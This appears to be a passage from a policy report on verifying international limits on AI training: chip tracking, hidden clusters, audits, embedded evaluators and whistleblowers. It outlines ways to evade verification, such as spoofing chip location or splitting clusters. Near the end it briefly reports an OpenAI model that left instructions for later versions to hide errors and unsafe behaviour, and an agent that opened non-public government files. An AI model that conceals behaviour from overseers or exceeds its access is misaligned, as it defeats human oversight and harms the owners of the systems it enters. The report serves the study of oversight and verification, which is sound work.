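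Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could install it in a small device in Singapore, which would answer on time while the chip worked somewhere else. A smuggler could more easily disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would then get no answer, just as it would from a chip that had broken or was sitting in a warehouse. If 0.5% of 20.2 million chips were unresponsive for innocent reasons, those 101,000 chips would be enough to conceal five clusters of 20,000, and someone would still have to search for them in person. Chips that stopped working without a regular licence, as in the FlexHEG proposal, would give owners a much stronger reason to keep them responsive.

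### Diversion cases and the American tracking bill

The US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of NBC reporting. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. The real number must be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, but even half as many would fill two clusters of 20,000. The charges are allegations, and they cover only shipments that investigators discovered.

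The same case probably helped to move legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, a week after the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The version Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. A June 2026 amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the department's final rule require reports when these mechanisms fail to confirm what they should.

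The feasibility of chip tracking is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could implement them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Facility inspections or company attestations, which are weaker methods than location signals, could also satisfy the bill.

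By November 2026 the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) appeared. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that NVIDIA has said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use NVIDIA's own tracking technology.

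Even a strict version of the act would provide only part of what an international agreement needs. It covers exported chips, so China would learn nothing from it about a hidden cluster in Nevada. It also doesn't address remote use. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, and those chips would pass every location check because they are where they are supposed to be. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

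### Power, cooling and satellite images

The hidden cluster's 20,000 chips also draw 14 megawatts at full load, not counting processors, network equipment and cooling. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts in total, which scales down to 30 megawatts for this cluster. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 megawatts for the same number of chips gives 26 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips gives 20. At 30 megawatts, the cluster would use about 260 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes.

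An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but it has other customers like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which its makers thought was probably too low. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Like AI clusters, these sites run day and night at a steady load, as do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. A verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation to examine the bills, but in a cheating state the company may be under government orders, and an owner with its own power station has no bill to examine.

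Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, and cooling equipment is the easiest feature to recognise in them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

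The hidden cluster draws 20 to 30 megawatts, and the classifier reliably found clusters as small as 10 megawatts. If the owner built it like an ordinary data centre, satellite images would probably reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be hard.

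False alarms would also limit a search. If a country has 100,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have 1,000 extra sites to examine. Satellite images can narrow down the places to inspect, but establishing what is inside requires an inspection or some other source.

An owner could try to hide a cluster from satellites by putting it on the seabed. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable there, but that repairs would be a severe problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and common network faults require someone to unplug and clean parts by hand. Microsoft's largest underwater test used 240 kilowatts, so a 30-megawatt cluster would need 125 capsules of that size. Satellites would be unlikely to detect the warm water, but they could observe the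 shipyards and the vessels that lay the power cables, of which there may be only 20 to 30 suitable ones. Teague and colleagues conclude that an owner would be more likely to hide a cluster underground or in a building disguised as ordinary industry.

### Split clusters and facilities with another purpose

The owner could also divide the 20,000 chips among many small sites. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each would draw 1 to 1.5 megawatts apiece and could use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. If there were 200 sites with 100 chips each, every site would fit in a 12-metre container and draw 100 to 150 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of mid-sized commercial electricity customers of that kind in the millions.

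Splitting a cluster slows training, though the low-communication methods that weaken bandwidth limits also reduce this slowdown. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that the slowdown will become small, so rules will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They describe this assumption as deliberately pessimistic, chosen so that their proposals will still work if it comes true. They think satellite images and other methods that don't need a state's cooperation can show the broad shape of its investments in computing and power, but reveal little about what the computers do.

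Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. They treat inspections of suspicious sites only as a supplement, because inspectors would struggle to find dispersed or well-hidden clusters. Tracking chips from the factory would still work, since each chip is registered wherever it ends up. It would work less well if the rules exempted small owners, an option Baker and colleagues leave open. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor groups of 16 or more H100s. A state could stay below that limit by registering 20,000 chips to about 1,300 front companies with 15 chips each. Many companies of the same size founded in the same year would be conspicuous, so the exemption would most help a state that set them up over several years.

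A cluster may also sit inside a facility with another declared purpose. The verifier has a good test for this at a cryptocurrency mine, but not at a steel mill or a university, because anyone can check a mine's output without repeating the work. A site that claims to mine with 75 megawatts should be able to show matching output. If it used 30 of those megawatts for AI chips, its output would be 40% lower than expected, unless its mining machines were more efficient than it declared.

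An undeclared cluster could also be hidden inside a declared data centre, a case Baker and colleagues list separately from standalone clusters. They suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design documents and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. At an AI data centre, inspectors would look for rooms, power lines and network cables missing from the plans, which is much easier before the builders close the walls.

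### Why smaller clusters become worth hiding

These estimates assume the agreement is about a cluster of 20,000 chips, but a smaller one may be enough. At 40% of peak speed, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. These chips need less than 5 megawatts, and a cluster of that size is too small for the satellite classifier.

Algorithms also improve, so the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ FLOP after t years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

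| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed for 90 days | Power at 1.5 kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.8 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 | 0.2 megawatts |

Faster chips would shrink the last two columns further. The supply balance also gets worse as the number of chips in the world grows, because if that number doubles while the error stays at 0.1%, twice as many chips can go missing unnoticed.

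As algorithms improve, an agreement that only forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP becomes less useful, though no harder to verify, because developers can reach the same capability with a permitted run. To keep covering that capability, the parties have to lower the limit, and then the verifier has to find smaller clusters. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their strict limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s and 480 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. With the same threefold improvement each year, the same capability would need only 10,000 chips after a little over three years, which is near the limit of what satellites can find.

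Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites get more expensive, but each chip in the registry is as easy to check as before. If the registry works, the search for hidden clusters matters mainly at the start, when a state joins the agreement with chips it bought earlier. This is an argument for starting the registry years before anyone signs a treaty, because every chip sold without a record adds to the stock that inspectors must later find.

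Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations of a given size indefinitely. They think it can monitor the most advanced systems long enough for others to prepare defences. Governments that needed more time could slow the trend by regulating chip production and purchases or large algorithmic experiments, an option Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

### Completeness in nuclear inspections

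Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration (what it reports is accurate) from its completeness (it leaves nothing out). Until the early 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on correctness. In Iraq, they regularly checked the nuclear material the state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting.

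The agency then sought wider powers. Under the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, states that accept it report much more about their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because enrichment leaves particles that are difficult to remove. AI training leaves no such residue. If the owner of a hidden cluster moves the chips out before an inspection, the inspectors will find an empty hall with unusually high cooling capacity. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend more on chip records and on arriving quickly.

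A system for detecting undeclared clusters would also need a rule for states that refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's failure to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, so inspectors can act without first finding the hidden plant. The IAEA also has other sources of leads on undeclared sites, including tips from national intelligence services.

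### How many inspections are enough

The 1963 test-ban talks show that when technical evidence is inconclusive, countries still have to agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could detect many underground nuclear explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect some of the suspicious locations. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

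If satellites and power records identified 50 suspicious buildings a year, one of which contained an undeclared AI cluster, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If better evidence reduced the list to ten buildings, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Better evidence would therefore help more than four extra inspections. Whether 30% is acceptable depends on how much a hidden cluster could achieve before the next year's inspections, and on how much each government fears that inspectors will spy on its other secrets.

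The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 therefore banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests without inspections. Underground tests remained legal. An equivalent AI agreement would limit training runs to about 10²⁷ FLOP, which satellites and chip counts could help verify now, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

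## What auditors, insiders and intelligence services can detect

Satellite images and chip registries can lead an inspector to a building, but they don't show what the chips inside are doing. The people who work there can often explain that. To train the undeclared model B, the developer of the 20,000-chip cluster needed engineers to write the code, a manager to assign them 8,000 chips and someone to run the machines. An auditor might find traces of this work in the company's records, one of these people might report it, or a foreign intelligence service might read their messages.

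Each source is better at noticing some omissions than others. The column on insiders draws on a list by Baker and colleagues.

| What the developer left out | On-site auditor | Insiders who would know | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on declared chips | Logged jobs that match no declared run | Researchers, managers, cluster staff | Stolen documents, intercepted messages |
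| Data used in a declared run | Download and storage records, if the auditor may open them | The few people who assembled the dataset | Little, without a source on the team |
| A whole cluster | Payments that no declared site explains | Also builders, guards, suppliers, and procurement and legal staff | Purchases, shipments and construction |

Undeclared data is the hardest omission for auditors, insiders and intelligence services to detect, because one person can add a file in a few minutes. A hidden cluster involves the most people, many of them outside the company.

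### What an auditor can compare

Large clusters run a job scheduler, a program that assigns work to chips and records who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. In the 20,000-chip cluster, training model A leaves 17.3 million chip-hours unaccounted for. If the developer says it used them to serve customers, the auditor can check how much usage those customers paid for. Suppose their bills account for only 3 million chip-hours. The auditor can then ask an engineer who works on the customer-facing service how many chips the team had. To hide B, the developer would have to falsify the scheduler's log, the bills and the engineer's account consistently.

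Publishing a hash of the log every day would stop people from changing entries later, but not from making false ones, so the auditor still needs evidence from the bills and the engineer.

Purchase records can point to a second cluster. At $30,000 per chip, another 20,000 H100s would cost $600 million, which is hard to hide in a company's accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits to check whether an organisation's cash flows are consistent, and simple plausibility checks, such as looking more closely at an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. They treat both as supplements because a company can forge documents, although forgery is riskier when employees might expose it. Neither check helps if a ministry or a separate company bought the chips, because the payment never appears in the developer's books.

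An auditor can see only the records the mandate gives access to. If the mandate covers model A, the developer can hand over every log entry filed under A's project name and omit the jobs for model B, which are filed under another name, without making a false statement. To find unlisted models, an auditor must be able to request the complete log and choose which entries to follow up.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

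In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

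Under this mandate, a METR researcher who can browse internal tools and talk to staff may come across an unlisted model. The researcher has the same access as the company's risk teams, however, so a project that the company hides from them would probably stay hidden from METR too. The mandate is still a large change from the earlier arrangement, in which METR reviewed a risk report using interviews with key employees, written answers and internal papers that Anthropic chose to share.

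Auditors may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The first test came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

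OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, says that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.
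- METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

All four start from models or runs that OpenAI has agreed to show them. Apollo is the most likely to come across an unlisted model, because it also examines how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI has not released. Its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models, but it could report anything suspicious to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

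For detecting undeclared work, the rules on talking to employees matter more than the list of models. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. An unapproved engineer therefore could not tell them about model B without OpenAI's involvement. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused, so outsiders will learn some of the limits on what assessors can see.

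In both programmes, the company chooses its examiners. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't pick its examiner or end the arrangement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Financial ties are a further problem. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

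### The White House accord, Illinois and the European Commission

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor to examine only one model, and the pledge gives nobody a right to search for any others.

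Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. Whether auditors can find unlisted models will depend on what they may request. An auditor who only checks the company's safety procedures against its list of covered models will take the list as given. An auditor who can request the scheduler logs for the whole year could find a 90-day run that started and finished between two visits, if the company has to keep the logs that long.

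Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that the developer should have reported, it can give the model that designation anyway. Of all these mandates, the Commission's is the only one that expressly covers a model the developer left out. But somebody has to tell the Commission about the model first, and the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The Act might not cover Model B at all, which the developer uses only to write its own software.

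### The case for whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three could expose any kind of violation, and none needs new chips. Scher and Thiergart also think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. The main uncertainty is how many people would take part in a violation and how loyal they would be.

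Large AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people in data centres, suppliers and product teams. Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. A developer that wanted to tamper with its chips would need hardware security specialists, and one researcher estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them. A verifier could therefore contact most of the leading ones and invite them to report anything suspicious.

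Regulators already have plenty of experience rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Each award is 10% to 30% of the fines collected with the tip's help, so those fines must have totaled at least $2 billion.

A state is harder to report on than a company because the state can watch an employee's computer and phone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The employee would look at the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. The verifier could take a hash of the file to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the developer gave the verifier. An engineer who had spent three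 months on B would see that it was missing from the list of training runs.

This procedure helps with a problem that no proof can solve. The engineer only has to notice that the list is wrong, and does not need to know that B was illegal or even that the developer was supposed to declare it.

A single technician can expose a secret programme. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and a detailed account of its weapons work. Israeli agents then abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The risk of such punishment helps explain why most technicians keep quiet.

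### How many insiders are enough

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each has a probability p of reporting it before it is over. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, 200 insiders give about an 87% chance of detection, and 20 give about 18%. Nobody has measured p for AI companies, so the 1% is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the verifier acts on every genuine report. If it acts on only half of them, the 87% falls to about 63%.

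The assumption of independence is doubtful because people in one organisation share the same managers, rumours and fears. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | 200 insiders | 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Each person reports independently with a 1% chance | 87% | 18% |
| In half of all organisations nobody dares to report; in the others each person has a 2% chance | 49% | 17% |
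| One punished colleague lowers everyone's chance to 0.25% | 39% | 5% |
| The developer picks people with only a 0.1% chance | 18% | 2% |

In the second row, the average chance per person is still 1%, but the large group loses almost half of its advantage. Adding people doesn't help in an organisation where nobody dares to speak. Shared influences can also help the verifier, for instance if a project frightens the whole team or one resignation encourages others.

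Recent firings at OpenAI are an example of a shared influence. The company fired three employees who worked on safety, for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Whichever side is right, if the remaining employees believe that their colleagues were fired for contact with evaluators, all of them become less likely to report, as in the third row.

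The Soviet biological weapons programme, a much larger test, employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s onwards. Yet Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. If 10,000 people had each had an independent 1% chance of revealing the programme, the chance of it staying secret would have been about 1 in 10⁴³. But most of the staff knew only their own task, and the state controlled their travel, their jobs and their families' safety. The n in the formula must count only people who know enough to recognise a violation and have a safe way to report it. They may be a small fraction of the staff.

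### When fewer people need to know

AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI, so a hidden project may need fewer people. If the team for B shrinks from 200 to 20, the formula's probability that at least one person reports falls from 87% to 18%. To restore it to 87%, each of the 20 would need about a 9.6% chance of reporting, almost ten times as high as before.

Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI could do all the engineering, some people would remain, such as managers, overseers of deployed models and the staff who build and maintain data centres. A technician who replaces cables would know about a hidden building full of chips, but at a declared site would see 20,000 busy chips without knowing that 8,000 of them were training something undeclared. Automation therefore weakens whistleblowing most against undeclared models and data.

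One response is to require AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them, which Baker and colleagues mention as a possible substitute for human informants. The developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know and could report it. Agents also leave written records of their work, which an auditor with a wide enough mandate could read in bulk, though these records may be misleading. UA.News reports that OpenAI found one of its models, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

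### Interviews

Interviews can expose lies by people who would never volunteer information, because liars have to keep their stories consistent. A verifier might separately ask five engineers what the 8,000 chips were doing in a given week. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, to protect trade secrets. They also warn against developing better lie detectors, which governments could easily abuse.

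The verifier needs to choose whom to interview. If 200 of a company's 500 technical staff know about B, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 20 know, the chance is a little over half, and that person still has to tell the verifier the truth. If the company picks the 20 interviewees, the chance can be zero. In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. According to UA.News, Apollo's researchers may suggest people to speak to at OpenAI, but the company selects them.

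A developer could also leave names off its staff list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and asking whether the number of employees is normal for the work. An impostor who took a real engineer's place would need to know the engineer's job, and would be one more person who could reveal the deception.

### National intelligence

Intelligence services don't need the other side's cooperation, so they are useful against a state that admits no auditors and jails whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, because giving an international inspectorate such powers would create a new risk for its members.

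Iran's enrichment programme shows how outside tips reach inspectors. An exile opposition group revealed the undeclared plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited in early 2003. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence services had been watching. Iran had written to the IAEA about it only days earlier. Both plants were large construction projects, as an undeclared cluster would be. Fine-tuning a model on 30 declared chips gives an intelligence service much less to find, unless it can break into the company's computers or recruit someone on the team.

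Evidence of a hidden cluster is hard to share because a government that reveals how it knows may lose its source, but without that information other countries have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each has an interest in doing so. This would not catch violations that the two agreed to overlook.

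Information from insiders can also be wrong. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his story to the UN Security Council in 2003. He later admitted making it up. For this reason, Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only after someone has independently confirmed their claims. A tip is most useful as a reason to send inspectors to a particular building or request a particular week's logs.

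Politics may matter more than any of these techniques. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and that the same will probably be true for AI. A government can have good evidence of a hidden cluster and still choose not to confront its owner.

### Omissions that nobody intended

So far we have assumed that somebody knows about the omission. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the company learned of it only in August. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as one of several cases that emerged after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in July for a complete list of its agents' access to government systems, the company could have answered sincerely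 and left this incident out.

If no insider knows about the problem, no one can report it. Interviews would fail too, because everyone would be telling the truth as they knew it. Even excellent access may not be enough for auditors. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does, but here the company doesn't know about the problem either.

Someone has to search the raw records without knowing in advance what is in them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI comes closest to this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will search one large training run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Other evidence lies outside the company. The operator of a government portal has its own access logs, and a network tap at the developer's data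 centre would have hashed the agent's traffic whether or not anyone at OpenAI had noticed it.

A declaration could omit models that the people writing it don't know about. A researcher might fine-tune a model over a weekend and forget it, a team might rent chips from a cloud company without telling them, or an agent with access to a cluster might start a training job that nobody asked for. Comparing the scheduler log with the declaration would catch the fine-tuned model and perhaps the agent's job, but the rented chips would appear only in the bills.

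A rule on declarations needs a procedure for corrections, because if a late correction brings the same penalty as a lie, a company that finds an old omission has reason to hide it and to avoid looking for others. The rule could require the developer to report an omission within a fixed number of days after discovering it, and to keep the logs that show when it found out. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification when findings are ambiguous, and point to the standing commissions that arms control treaties use for such questions. A dishonest developer would exploit this leniency by calling a hidden model an oversight. An auditor could test that excuse by checking how many people had worked on the model and for how long, since a developer would not run 8,000 chips for 90 days by mistake.
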